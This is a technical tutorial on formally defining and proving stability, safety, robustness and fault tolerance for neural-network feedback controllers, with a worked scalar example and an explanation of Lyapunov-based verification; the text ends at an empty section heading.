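# Formal definitions of trustworthiness for machine-learning control systems: stability, safety, robustness and fault tolerance

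## Feedback control, learned controllers and what a formal property says

A machine-learning control system is a feedback loop in which a trained model computes, or helps to compute, the commands that drive a physical system such as an aircraft, a robot or a power grid. Mistakes can break equipment or hurt people, so operators and regulators want reasons to trust the system before it runs. Control theory, the mathematical study of feedback, defines properties precisely enough to prove or refute them, and four matter most here. Stability means the motion stays bounded. Safety means the system never violates its constraints. Robustness means a property still holds under perturbation, and fault tolerance means a property still holds when a sensor or actuator fails.

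### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how the plant will move. For a car on a straight road, position and speed may be enough. Sensors measure some or all of the state. A controller turns these measurements into a command u, which an actuator, such as a motor or a valve, applies to the plant. The machine-learning literature calls the controller a policy and writes it as π. The plant is also subject to a disturbance w, an unknown input such as gusts, slopes or changing loads. The plant and controller together form the closed loop, in which each affects the other.

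A thermostat is a feedback controller that measures the temperature and adds heat when the room is too cold. A heater on a timer runs without measuring anything, which engineers call open-loop control. *Physical AI* (2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory monograph on AI systems that act in the physical world, explains why measurement helps. If a motor delivers less torque than the command requires, or a robot arm picks up an object of unknown mass, a precomputed command cannot correct the error, whereas feedback responds to the changed motion. But a feedback loop can be unstable even if every correction is meant to reduce the error. A correction that is too strong or too late can push the plant past its target, and the next correction can push it further past on the other side.

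Digital controllers work in time steps, numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. One equation then describes the plant:

x[k+1] = f(x[k], u[k], w[k])

The function f, the dynamics, gives the next state from the present state, the command and the disturbance. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) start from this equation in their tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* and add a sensor equation, a controller and constraints. The sensor equation y[k] = h(x[k], v[k]) describes the measurement y, with noise v. The controller is a rule u[k] = π(x[k]), or π(y[k]) when it has only the measurements. Constraints take the form g(x[k], u[k]) ≤ 0, so a speed limit becomes "speed minus limit is at most zero".

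Substituting the rule into the dynamics gives x[k+1] = f(x[k], π(x[k]), w[k]), so the starting state and the disturbances alone determine every future state. All four properties are claims about this combined equation, not just the controller. The same neural network can produce a stable system with one plant and an unstable system with a slightly different one.

### How training produces a controller

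Engineers can fit a model of the plant to recorded data and then design the controller from the model. If the dynamics are close to linear, x[k+1] = Ax[k] + Bu[k], ordinary least squares estimates the matrices A and B from past states and commands. For more complicated plants, engineers fit a neural network or a statistical model, often only to the part of the motion that a physics-based model doesn't explain. The controller's quality then depends on how accurate the model is where no data was collected. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a car on bumpy ground. A fitted formula with the correct periodic shape predicted the terrain well even across a gap in the measurements, but the wrong shape could make predictions biased and overconfident. They then used a learned terrain model to plan the car's motion under a speed limit of 0.6. With no allowance for the model's uncertainty,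 the car exceeded the limit. Adding a margin of two predicted standard deviations reduced the violations but worsened performance on the task.

Reinforcement learning can do without a model. A training program tries out commands, usually in a simulator, records a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the controller's parameters so that the total reward rises. The quantity it maximises is

E[ r(x[0], u[0]) + γ r(x[1], u[1]) + γ² r(x[2], u[2]) + … ]

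where r is the reward, γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and E denotes the average over all the randomness in the runs. In the tutorial's example the task is to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. The reward is highest with the pole upright, the cart near the centre and the pole turning slowly. Positions far from the centre earn less, but a lower reward does not rule them out. To hold the cart between −1 and 2.4, Schoellig and colleagues added a safety filter, a separate component that changes unsafe commands before they reach the plant.

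Imitation learning uses an expert instead of a reward. It trains a network on pairs of states and expert commands, so that the network reproduces the expert's command in each state. The expert may be a human operator, or it may be an optimisation program that computes excellent commands too slowly for real-time use, in which case the network serves as a fast approximation. Small copying errors matter more than in ordinary prediction because each command affects the next state. An error can take the plant into states that the expert never visited, where the network has no training examples.

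### Why a good average is not a guarantee

Reinforcement learning optimises an average, so it can rank a controller that occasionally crashes above one that never does. Suppose controller A scores 100 on 999 test runs and crashes on the thousandth, scoring 0, while controller B scores 99 every time. A ranks above B because its average is 99.9.

Some training methods try to deal with this by limiting the average number of steps outside the constraints to, say, 0.1 per run. A controller that breaks no constraint in 99 runs and spends ten steps outside them in the hundredth meets that limit exactly. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) also objects that such methods establish even the average only empirically and give no formal guarantee that the system will respect its constraints. Schoellig and colleagues' overview of methods lists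 the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

Testing cannot show that a controller behaves correctly on every run, because each test covers one starting state and one sequence of disturbances, and there are infinitely many of both. Many test runs without a failure can support a claim about how probable failure is, provided that the tests resemble the conditions of use.

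### What a formal property is

Formal verification, which developed around computer hardware and software, deals with statements about every run of a system. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that system M satisfies property P in environment E. In traditional verification, P is a universally quantified statement, such as "for all execution sequences, the program does not deadlock". A verification tool looks for a proof of P or a counterexample. When M is a control system, E can be the model of its surroundings that closes the feedback loop.

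For a control system, a typical formal property reads as follows:

*For every starting state x[0] in a set X₀, for every disturbance sequence with all its values in a set W, and for every time k ≥ 0, the closed loop satisfies g(x[k], u[k]) ≤ 0.*

A single trajectory that violates the property refutes the claim that the system satisfies it. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) applies the same standard to trained controllers, so a system strictly satisfies a property only if every trajectory it can produce satisfies it. The sentence contains three "for alls", and changing any one of them changes the claim.

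Many stability theorems are local, meaning they cover only starting states within some distance r of the equilibrium, the state in which the undisturbed loop remains. Such a theorem may establish that r exists without giving its size. A robot that recovers from every push of up to one degree and one that recovers from every push of up to thirty degrees can both be "stable" in this sense.

The claim depends just as much on which disturbances the set W allows. If W contains only zero, the claim concerns an idealised plant with no disturbances. If W is a bounded set, the claim covers the worst possible sequence within the bounds, including one that an adversary might pick. If the disturbance w is random, engineers usually replace "for every disturbance" with a statement about probabilities or averages.

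A state can satisfy every constraint now even though a later violation is unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a wall at motorway speed cannot stop in time if it is one metre away. Safety proofs therefore rely on a set of states that satisfy the constraints and that trajectories never leave. Some guarantees cover only a finite horizon of N steps.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review, grades safety claims by how strongly they guarantee that a system satisfies its constraints. At the highest level, the system satisfies each constraint at all times. At the middle level, it satisfies each constraint with at least a chosen probability p. At the lowest level, the design only encourages satisfaction, for instance by penalizing violations in the objective. At the middle level, it matters whether p applies to each step or to the whole run, because a per-step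 guarantee is much weaker. If a constraint holds with probability 0.99 at each step, and the steps are independent, it holds throughout a 100-step run with a probability of only about 0.37.

The order of the words can matter too. "For every run there is a bound on the state" allows the bound to grow without limit from one run to the next. An engineer can design to the stronger claim, "there is a bound that covers every run", because a single design has to handle all of them.

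People choose the sets X₀ and W and the model f. As Brunke and colleagues point out, safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formulation of the problem. If a gust exceeds W, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. Wing identifies a harder version of this difficulty for machine-learned models in general: it is unclear what to quantify over, because nobody wants a property to hold for all conceivable data, and the data that the model will meet are hard to specify. Much of this difficulty disappears when a controller reads only a few physical quantities, since "all tilts up to ten degrees" is an exact set. It remains when a controller works from camera images, because no one has a comparable description of all the images a street can produce.

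### Learned and learning controllers

A learned controller is a fixed function π after training, however complicated its network, so a proof about the closed loop remains valid as long as the plant matches the assumptions. A learning controller keeps updating its parameters θ from incoming data during operation. Its command is u[k] = π(x[k], θ[k]), so a proof must account for how x and θ change together.

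Both kinds have counterparts in classical control theory. Brunke and colleagues describe robust control as designing one controller for all disturbances in a stated range, then leaving it unchanged, and adaptive control as adjusting parameters online to suit current conditions. Most results on neural-network controllers concern the frozen kind, and for the purposes of a proof, a retrained network is a new controller.

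A stability proof can cover a whole class of learned controllers. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) builds on max-pressure control, a family of rules that give the green light to the movements with the greatest difference between upstream and downstream queues. A learned policy sets only the weights with which the controller blends several such rules. The paper proves that the queues remain stable for every average traffic demand in a stated set, under any policy that uses admissible weights and no information from the future. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the policy without a new proof, as long as it still meets these conditions. However, learning can only adjust a structure that was already stable, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will converge or find the best weights.

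### Four definitions side by side

| Property | Definition in one line | What it quantifies over |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The state stays bounded, and stays near the equilibrium if it starts near it | All starting states in a region and all future times; with disturbances, all sequences within a bound |
| Safety | The closed loop never violates a constraint | All starting states in a safe set, all disturbances in a named set, all future times |
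| Robustness | A named property survives perturbation | All models or disturbances in an uncertainty set, plus everything the named property covers |
| Fault tolerance | A named property survives a fault | All faults on a stated list, plus everything the named property covers |

Stability and safety are claims about trajectories, and neither implies the other. Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph gives the example of a stable robot that passes through an obstacle on its way to the goal. Conversely, a vehicle can be safe without being stable if it wanders inside its lane forever and never settles. Usage varies, and Brunke and colleagues count stability guarantees among the safety constraints.

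A claim that a controller is robust or fault tolerant is incomplete until it specifies which property the controller retains and under which perturbations. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey, specifies the retained properties, describing robustness as maintaining control stability and state invariants under noise, sensor drift and mechanical disturbances. *Controller Design via Experimental Exploration with Robustness Guarantees* (2020) specifies both the property and the perturbations. It defines robustly stabilising controllers as those that stabilise the plant for all uncertainties in a named set. There are typically far fewer of these than controllers that would stabilise the one true plant, and the best of them can never outperform the best of the larger group. Since the designer does not know which plant in the set is the true one, the paper treats this difference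 as performance given up for safety.

"Robustness" has another meaning in machine learning, which causes much confusion. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, uses it for a model's resilience to inputs unlike its training data, and notes that people who model dynamic systems use the word interchangeably with "stability". A network whose outputs barely change when its inputs do is robust in the machine-learning sense, but it can still destabilise the plant it controls.

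Like robustness, fault tolerance means keeping a property despite a change, but here the change is a fault in a component, such as a biased sensor or a motor that delivers half the commanded output. The property kept is often weaker than the original. For example, an aircraft that has lost an engine must remain controllable, but it need not climb as well as before.

These four properties are drawn from control theory and are not a standard list. Shanghai AI Laboratory uses a similar grouping of stability, robustness, adaptation and safety, which it treats as answers to distinct questions that each need their own argument. *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system* (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2024) studies software that recommends actions to nuclear reactor operators. It divides trustworthiness into reliability, security, safety, resilience, privacy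 and explainability, but evaluates only safety. Nesti's 2026 article on AI in cyber-physical systems names safety, security and time predictability. Standards and laws have even longer lists. The four properties here have a narrower scope, but their advantage is that each has an exact mathematical form, which Wing doubts will ever be true of properties such as transparency. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI in general should follow control engineering by defining stability and robustness generically before adapting them to particular systems.

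### A running example

A plant with a single number as its state is enough to show how the definitions differ. The one below is an invention for illustration, and its quantities have no units:

x[k+1] = 1.2x[k] + u[k] + w[k], with |w[k]| ≤ 0.1, |u[k]| ≤ 1 and the constraint |x[k]| ≤ 6

The three limits are of different kinds. The limit on u is a fact about the actuator, which cannot push harder than 1. The limit on w is an assumption about the surroundings and could be wrong. The limit on x is a requirement, and we must prove that the closed loop meets it.

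The controller is a network, frozen after training, that behaves like u = −0.7x with the magnitude of u clipped at 1. At x = 1 it commands −0.7. At x = 5, −0.7x is −3.5, so the plant receives the clipped value, −1.

Without the controller, the plant is unstable. When u and w are both zero, each step multiplies the state by 1.2. A state that starts at 1 grows to 1.2, then 1.44, and after ten steps it is about 6.2 and has broken the constraint. A state that starts at zero stays there if nothing disturbs it, but a single disturbance of 0.1 in the first step takes it past 6 by step 24.

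## Stability as boundedness

Connecting the trained network to the running example changes how the plant behaves. While |x| is below about 1.43, the command −0.7x stays within the actuator's limit of 1, and the closed loop is

x[k+1] = 1.2x[k] − 0.7x[k] + w[k] = 0.5x[k] + w[k]

With no disturbance, the state halves at every step and approaches zero. With a steady disturbance of 0.1, a state that starts at 1 moves to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and settles towards 0.2 rather than zero, although the controller is working as designed. Definitions of stability in control theory differ over whether such a loop must converge to zero or only stay bounded.

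### Bounded inputs and bounded outputs

One definition treats the closed loop as a box with an input, here the disturbance w, and an output y, here the state. The loop is bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stable if every bounded input produces a bounded output:

if there is a number c with |w[k]| ≤ c for all k, then there is a number d with |y[k]| ≤ d for all k

A linear system is BIBO stable exactly when the sizes of its response at each step after a single push have a finite sum. In the example, a disturbance of 1 at one step, followed by zeros, produces the states 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2. Any longer disturbance is a sum of such pushes, scaled and delayed, so a disturbance that never exceeds 0.1 in size can move the state at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 from zero. Without the controller, the response keeps growing, so the sum is infinite.

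This calculation starts the plant at rest, so it omits the effect of the starting state. Sontag's survey of feedback theory, *Stability and Stabilization*, traces the input-output approach to work that began in the 1960s and contrasts it with the state-space approach, which starts from the stability of the undisturbed system. The two approaches agree for linear systems under mild conditions but can disagree badly for nonlinear systems, which include nearly every loop with a neural network in it.

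### Stability of an equilibrium

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the state-space definitions in 1892. They concern an undisturbed loop and its equilibrium, which we can place at x = 0. The equilibrium is stable in Lyapunov's sense if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that any trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever.

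Modern texts usually write this with comparison functions. A function γ belongs to class K if it is continuous and strictly increasing and γ(0) = 0, as with γ(s) = 3s. Writing ‖x‖ for the size of the state, the equilibrium is stable if there are a class K function γ and a radius r > 0 such that

‖x[k]‖ ≤ γ(‖x[0]‖) for all k ≥ 0, whenever ‖x[0]‖ < r

Since γ goes to zero as its argument does, a trajectory that starts close enough to the equilibrium stays close to it. The trajectory need not converge to the equilibrium. For example, a frictionless pendulum is stable about its lowest point even though it swings forever.

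Asymptotic stability adds convergence, and for this the bound has to fade with time. A function β(s, k) belongs to class KL if it is a class K function of s for each fixed k, and decreases to zero as k grows for each fixed s. An example is 3s × 0.5^k. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if, for some such β and all starts within some radius,

‖x[k]‖ ≤ β(‖x[0]‖, k) for all k ≥ 0

The undisturbed running example satisfies this near zero with β(s, k) = 0.5^k s. When β shrinks by a constant factor at each step, as it does here, the stability is exponential. The inequality ensures that a trajectory that starts small stays small, because its norm never exceeds β(‖x[0]‖, 0), and that it tends to zero, because β does. Convergence alone is not enough for stability, because in some systems every trajectory converges to the equilibrium but some that start very close to it first move far away.

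### Disturbances that never stop

Wind, friction and sensor noise act on a control loop for as long as it runs, so the loop generally cannot converge to a point. In the running example, the disturbance w[k] arrives after the controller has chosen u[k], so even the ideal command u = −1.2x, which cancels the plant's own motion, leaves x[k+1] = w[k]. Requiring convergence would rule out every controller for this plant, so the natural requirement is that the state stays within a small bound.

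A closed loop is ultimately bounded if there is a number b such that, from every start in a given region,

lim sup ‖x[k]‖ ≤ b as k → ∞

In words, the state eventually stays within b plus any margin, however small. The time this takes may depend on the start, but b may not. Adding up the fading effects of the start and of all the disturbances gives the bound for the example:

|x[k]| ≤ 0.5^k|x[0]| + 0.1(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) ≤ 0.5^k|x[0]| + 0.2

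The ultimate bound is 0.2, and the steady disturbance of 0.1 shows that no smaller number would do.

Input-to-state stability (ISS), which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, generalises this inequality to nonlinear systems. A closed loop is input-to-state stable if there are a class KL function β and a class K function γ such that, for every start and every bounded disturbance,

‖x[k]‖ ≤ β(‖x[0]‖, k) + γ(largest ‖w[j]‖ for j < k)

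The first term bounds the fading effect of the initial state, and the second bounds the lasting effect of the disturbance. For the linear loop x[k+1] = 0.5x[k] + w[k], they are 0.5^k|x[0]| and twice the largest disturbance. If the disturbance is zero, the second term is zero and the bound reduces to asymptotic stability. As k grows, the first term approaches zero and γ gives an ultimate bound for each size of disturbance. Sontag also reports a converse, that a system is input-to-state stable if it is stable when undisturbed and has such an ultimate bound for every disturbance. The converse is much harder to prove.

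Asymptotic stability alone does not provide this protection. Sontag gives a continuous-time example with the plant ẋ = x + (x² + 1)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of x. The obvious controller, u = −2x/(x² + 1), cancels the nonlinear part and leaves ẋ = −x, which converges from every start. If a disturbance v is added to the command, the loop becomes ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)v. A steady v of 1 then sends the state to infinity in finite time. Even v = 1/√(2t + 2), which fades to zero, makes a state that starts at √2 grow as √(2t + 2). A second controller subtracts a further x from the command. Both controllers pass every test without disturbances, but the second also keeps the state bounded under any bounded disturbance. Its loop is ẋ = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)v, and the cubic term outweighs the disturbance term at large x.

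The input can also be a command from an operator. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* describes a robot arm that rotates and extends under a standard tracking controller. The arm settles at any constant target, but certain bounded, time-varying targets excite a resonance that makes its motion grow without limit.

| Notion | Disturbance | What it guarantees | Must the state converge? |
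|---|---|---|---|
| BIBO stability | Any bounded input | The output stays bounded | No |
| Lyapunov stability | None | A state that starts near the equilibrium stays near it | No |
| Asymptotic stability | None | The state also tends to the equilibrium | Yes |
| Ultimate boundedness | Within a stated bound | The state ends up within a fixed distance b | No |
| Input-to-state stability | Any bounded input | A fading effect of the start plus a term that grows with the disturbance | Only if the disturbance dies out |

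### Lyapunov's direct method

All these definitions concern infinitely long trajectories, which we cannot compute one by one. Lyapunov's direct method lets us check a condition on a single step instead. For example, a pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still, and we can conclude this without solving its equations of motion. The method works with any function V that decreases along trajectories as the pendulum's energy does, even if V has no physical meaning.

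Schoellig and colleagues state the method for discrete-time systems. V must satisfy α₁(‖x‖) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(‖x‖), where α₁ and α₂ are class K functions that grow without limit. V is therefore zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and large only when the state is large. If V never increases from one step to the next in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, the equilibrium is stable. If V decreases at each step by at least α₃(‖x‖), where α₃ is another such function, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

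The argument for the first claim is one line:

α₁(‖x[k]‖) ≤ V(x[k]) ≤ V(x[0]) ≤ α₂(‖x[0]‖)

If the initial state x[0] is small, the right-hand side is small, so the left-hand side and therefore the state stay small. The initial state must also be small enough that all states with V no greater than V(x[0]) lie inside the neighbourhood where the condition holds, because otherwise the trajectory could leave it.

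For the second claim, V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit. If that limit were positive, the state would always be at least some positive distance r from the equilibrium, and V would drop by at least α₃(r) at every step. After enough steps V would be negative, which is impossible. The limit is therefore zero, and the state converges to the equilibrium.

The input-to-state version allows the disturbance to push V up:

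V(x[k+1]) − V(x[k]) ≤ −α₃(‖x[k]‖) + σ(‖w[k]‖)

where σ is a class K function. Let σ̄ be the largest value of the last term, and call a state large if α₃(‖x‖) is at least 2σ̄. At a large state V falls by at least half of α₃(‖x‖), so the state cannot remain large forever. At any other state V may rise, but by no more than σ̄. V therefore ends up below a fixed level and stays there, and the level depends only on the size of the disturbance.

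For the running example we can take V(x) = |x|. Near zero, |0.5x + w| − |x| is at most −0.5|x| + |w|, so V falls whenever |x| exceeds 0.2, the same ultimate bound as before. Sontag cites a theorem that every input-to-state stable system has such a function, but the theorem doesn't give a practical way to find it. The algebra is rarely as easy as in this example, and for a loop with a neural network, engineers need a computer to check the inequality at every state.

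If the disturbance is random, the usual counterpart of an ultimate bound is mean-square boundedness, meaning that the average of ‖x[k]‖² over many runs stays finite as k grows. The one-step condition then limits the expected change in V. In the form Schoellig and colleagues give, this change, given the present state, is at most −ℓ(x) + c, where ℓ is positive away from the equilibrium and c measures the lasting effect of the noise. The long-run average of ℓ is then at most c. If w in the running example is uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, independently at each step, the average of x² settles at about 0.0044, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.07, about a third of the worst-case bound. Under unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, even a loop with a small average ‖x‖² will occasionally move far from the equilibrium.

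### A network's error as a disturbance

A trained network only approximates −0.7x. Suppose its output is −0.7x + e, where the error e never exceeds 0.05 in magnitude. Near the origin the loop becomes

x[k+1] = 0.5x[k] + e[k] + w[k]

The error and the disturbance together are at most 0.15, so the ultimate bound rises from 0.2 to 2 × 0.15 = 0.3. The proof needs no other fact about the network, such as its size or how it was trained.

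Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, apply this idea to networks that give fast approximations of model predictive control. A predictive controller plans the best sequence of commands over a short horizon, applies the first command and plans again at the next step. If a change in the command changes the next state by at most L times as much, an error of ε in the command acts like a disturbance of at most Lε on the state. In the running example, L is 1. Alsmeier and colleagues design the predictive controller to be input-to-state stable under disturbances of this size, so the network has the same property.

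The network generally does not inherit convergence. If e is always 0.05 and w is zero, the example settles at 0.1 instead of 0. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for its method, which is input-to-state stable despite approximation errors and becomes asymptotically stable if the errors vanish.

All of this depends on the error bound holding at every state the loop may visit, including states that were not in the training data. Alsmeier and colleagues derive such a bound from the spacing of the data:

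error at x ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × distance to a nearby training point + error at that point

Here L₁ and L₂ limit how steeply the expert's command and the network's output can change with the state. Suppose that in the running example the expert's slope is at most 0.7, the network's is at most 0.9 and the training error is at most 0.01. To keep the error within 0.05, every state must then lie within 0.025 of a training point. About 180 evenly spaced points cover the range from −4.5 to 4.5. With four state variables of the same range, the same spacing would take over a billion points (180⁴). The inequality can also fail where the expert's command jumps between neighbouring states, so the training point must lie in the same smooth region as x, which close spacing does not ensure.

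Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, check the bound statistically instead. They fix the largest permitted error in advance, design the predictive controller with margins for it, and train the network. They then estimate the probability that the error stays within the limit along a whole closed-loop trajectory. If the probability is too low, they add data and train again. Their stability theorems are exact, but they assume that the error stays within the limit, which the check shows only to be probable.

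The margins can be restrictive. Yu and colleagues bound how far an error can move the predicted state after i steps by adding up its growth through the plant, ignoring the controller's later corrections. In the running example, this calculation gives a bound of about 1.3 after ten steps for an error of 0.05 per step, whereas with feedback the error never contributes more than 0.1. Alsmeier and colleagues use the same kind of margin and acknowledge that over long horizons it may, in extreme cases, leave the planner with no feasible plan.

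### Why clipping makes stability local

So far the state has been close enough to zero for the actuator to deliver the full command. Above x = 1.43 it delivers only −1, and the loop becomes

x[k+1] = 1.2x[k] − 1 + w[k]

In the worst case, w is always 0.1. The state then falls only if 1.2x − 0.9 is less than x, that is, if x is below 4.5. At exactly 4.5 it stays constant, and above 4.5 its distance from 4.5 grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. A state that starts at 4.6 violates the constraint |x| ≤ 6 at step 15, while one that starts at 4.4 is back in the unclipped range by step 19 and ends up near 0.2. The same holds with the signs reversed, so in the worst case the state stays bounded only if it starts with |x| ≤ 4.5. The network's error of 0.05 does not change this limit, because the network's output there is about −3.15, which the actuator clips to −1 with or without the error.

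The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium. Without disturbances, it is |x| < 5 here. With disturbances, the outcome for starting states with |x| between 4.5 and 5.5 depends on which disturbances occur, and above 5.5 the state always escapes. Larger disturbances shrink the region from which recovery is certain. If w can reach 0.3, the limit of that region falls from 4.5 to 3.5 while the ultimate bound rises to 0.6. The limit and the bound meet when w can reach about 0.71, and beyond that the worst case escapes from every starting state. The clipped loop is therefore only locally input-to-state stable, because the full property must hold for all starting states and all bounded disturbances.

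More training cannot change the limit of 4.5, because −1 is already the strongest command available. Stein (2003), the printed version of the 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, states more generally that no controller can stabilise an unstable plant from every starting state if the plant's actuators have limits. If the plant starts far enough along the direction in which it diverges, the divergence is stronger than the actuators' largest push. The argument also covers limits on how fast an actuator can move.

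Stein illustrates this with the X-29, a research aircraft so unstable in some conditions that, without control, a small pitch deviation would double in about 0.12 seconds. In simulations of a prototype controller with rate-limited control surfaces, small commands produced an orderly response with about 100% overshoot. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their rate limit, and commands only slightly larger than those made the aircraft diverge. A prototype of another unstable aircraft, the Saab Gripen, crashed on landing in 1989. The official conclusions were not yet out when Stein described the accident, but media reports attributed the crash to how the control laws behaved when the surfaces reached their rate limits. Stein concludes that engineers must limit what operators can command and verify that the worst external upset cannot push the state out of the region of attraction.

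For a neural-network controller, the exact region of attraction is usually unknown, and a proof covers only part of it. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) studies a plant that no controller can stabilise globally, controlled by a small network trained on 62,500 samples from a predictive controller. The proven region was smaller in volume than the set of states from which the predictive controller could find a plan, but it included some states outside that set. The proof does not show whether states outside the proven region converge.

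### Bounded but too large

A stability theorem often proves that a bound exists without showing that it is small. Sontag describes input-to-state stability as deliberately qualitative, since the definition requires only that some β and γ exist. That suits a general theory, but an engineer needs to know the bound's numerical value.

Large motion can occur even without disturbances. Consider a loop with two state variables:

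x₁[k+1] = 0.5x₁[k] + 100x₂[k]
x₂[k+1] = 0.5x₂[k]

The system is exponentially stable, and therefore asymptotically stable. Starting from x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, however, x₁ jumps to 100 and stays there for another step before it begins to fall. The definition of asymptotic stability permits this because its class KL function can start at any multiple of the initial distance from the equilibrium.

With disturbances, a weak controller can satisfy the definition near the equilibrium and still let the state grow without bound. Suppose training had produced u = −0.21x for the running example. The undisturbed loop near zero is x[k+1] = 0.99x[k], which is asymptotically stable. If the actuator had no limit, the loop would also be input-to-state stable, but its ultimate bound would be 0.1/0.01 = 10, which is outside the constraint of 6. With the real actuator, a steady disturbance of 0.1 carries the state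 from zero past 4.5 by step 60, after which even the strongest command cannot bring it back while the disturbance lasts. The state breaks the constraint at step 74 and keeps growing.

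## How the stability of a neural-network controller is proved

Engineers use a verifier to check the Lyapunov condition for a control loop that contains a neural network. A verifier is a program that either proves an inequality for every state in a region or reports that it could not. It computes a bound that holds for a whole box of states, rather than checking them one at a time.

### From the theorem to a condition on a box

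The engineer first needs a candidate for V. It is often a second neural network, which the training program fits together with the controller. The formula for V can guarantee, before training starts, that V is zero at the equilibrium x* and positive everywhere else. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

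Here φ is the network, R is a matrix that training also adjusts, I is the identity matrix, ε is a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The first term is never negative and is zero at x*. The matrix εI + RᵀR maps only the zero vector to zero, so the second term is positive at every state except x*. V is therefore zero at x* and positive everywhere else, so only its decrease needs a proof.

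V has to decrease only where the engineer claims stability. The natural region is the set of states with V below some level ρ, because a trajectory along which V falls cannot leave it. But verifiers work on boxes, in which each state variable ranges over an interval, and the set V < ρ rarely has that shape. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a box B and then looked for the largest set V < ρ that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues instead check the following condition at every state x in B, where x⁺ is the next state and κ is a number between 0 and 1:

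either V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B, or V(x) ≥ ρ

States with V at or above ρ pass automatically because the claim does not cover them. From any other state in B, the next state is also in B and has a smaller V, so the same argument applies to it. V shrinks by at least the factor 1 − κ at each step, and the state converges. Every state in B with V < ρ therefore belongs to the region of attraction.

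In an example from the same paper, the plant has two state variables, B is the square where each variable is between −1 and 1, V is the squared distance from zero, and the controller shrinks the state by 10% per step. The older method proves convergence only inside the unit circle. The new condition proves it on the whole square, whose area is 27% larger, and the verifier doesn't have to prove that V decreases at states about which the engineer makes no claim.

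### Bounding the change in V

A small check on the running example shows what the verifier computes. Take the states from 0.5 to 1.4, where the actuator delivers the full command u = −0.7x, and ask only whether V = |x| falls. The change in V is

|1.2x + u + w| − |x|

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, finds the range of each term separately. The term 1.2x lies between 0.6 and 1.68, u between −0.98 and −0.35, and w between −0.1 and 0.1. The next state is at most 1.68 − 0.35 + 0.1 = 1.43. Since |x| is at least 0.5, V changes by at most 1.43 − 0.5 = +0.93. Only a negative bound would prove that V decreases, so this result is inconclusive. The true worst case is a change of −0.15, at x = 0.5 and w = 0.1. The bound is loose because it uses x = 1.4 for the term 1.2x but x = 0.5 for u and |x|.

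This mismatch is smaller on a narrower interval. Between 0.5 and 0.6, the same calculation gives 0.72 − 0.35 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.03, which proves the decrease on that interval. A program that halves every inconclusive interval proves the decrease on the whole range from 0.5 to 1.4 after computing 11 bounds, with the range divided into six pieces. The pieces have to be far smaller nearer to 0.2, where the worst change is zero. A piece that starts at 0.21 can be only about 0.004 wide.

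Linear bound propagation avoids most of this splitting by keeping x as a symbol. The next state is positive for x between 0.5 and 1.4, so the change is 1.2x − 0.7x + w − x = −0.5x + w. A single calculation gives the exact maximum of this change over the range, which is −0.15.

A neural network is not linear, so the method encloses each nonlinear step between two straight lines. The most common neuron computes ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). If z keeps one sign over the box, the neuron's output is exactly 0 or exactly z. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number h, then

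αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The clipped command in the running example has this form, since u = −1 + ReLU(1 − 0.7x) for positive x. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the quantity z = 1 − 0.7x falls from 0.3 to −0.4, and the upper line works out as 0.6 − 0.3x. The change in V is therefore at most

1.2x − 1 + (0.6 − 0.3x) + 0.1 − x = −0.3 − 0.1x

This is at most −0.4 on the interval, so V decreases there even though the interval contains the point where clipping begins. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of +0.8, which is too loose to prove the decrease.

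For a deep network, the verifier starts at the output and substitutes one layer at a time until only x remains. To get an upper bound, it uses a neuron's upper line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on one of these verifiers, that a pass takes about as much computation as a gradient during training. Sines, products and many other operations have enclosing lines too, so the verifier can track x through the plant, the controller and V as one long expression. The same program can check the barrier conditions that engineers use for safety.

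### Splitting until the verifier reaches an answer

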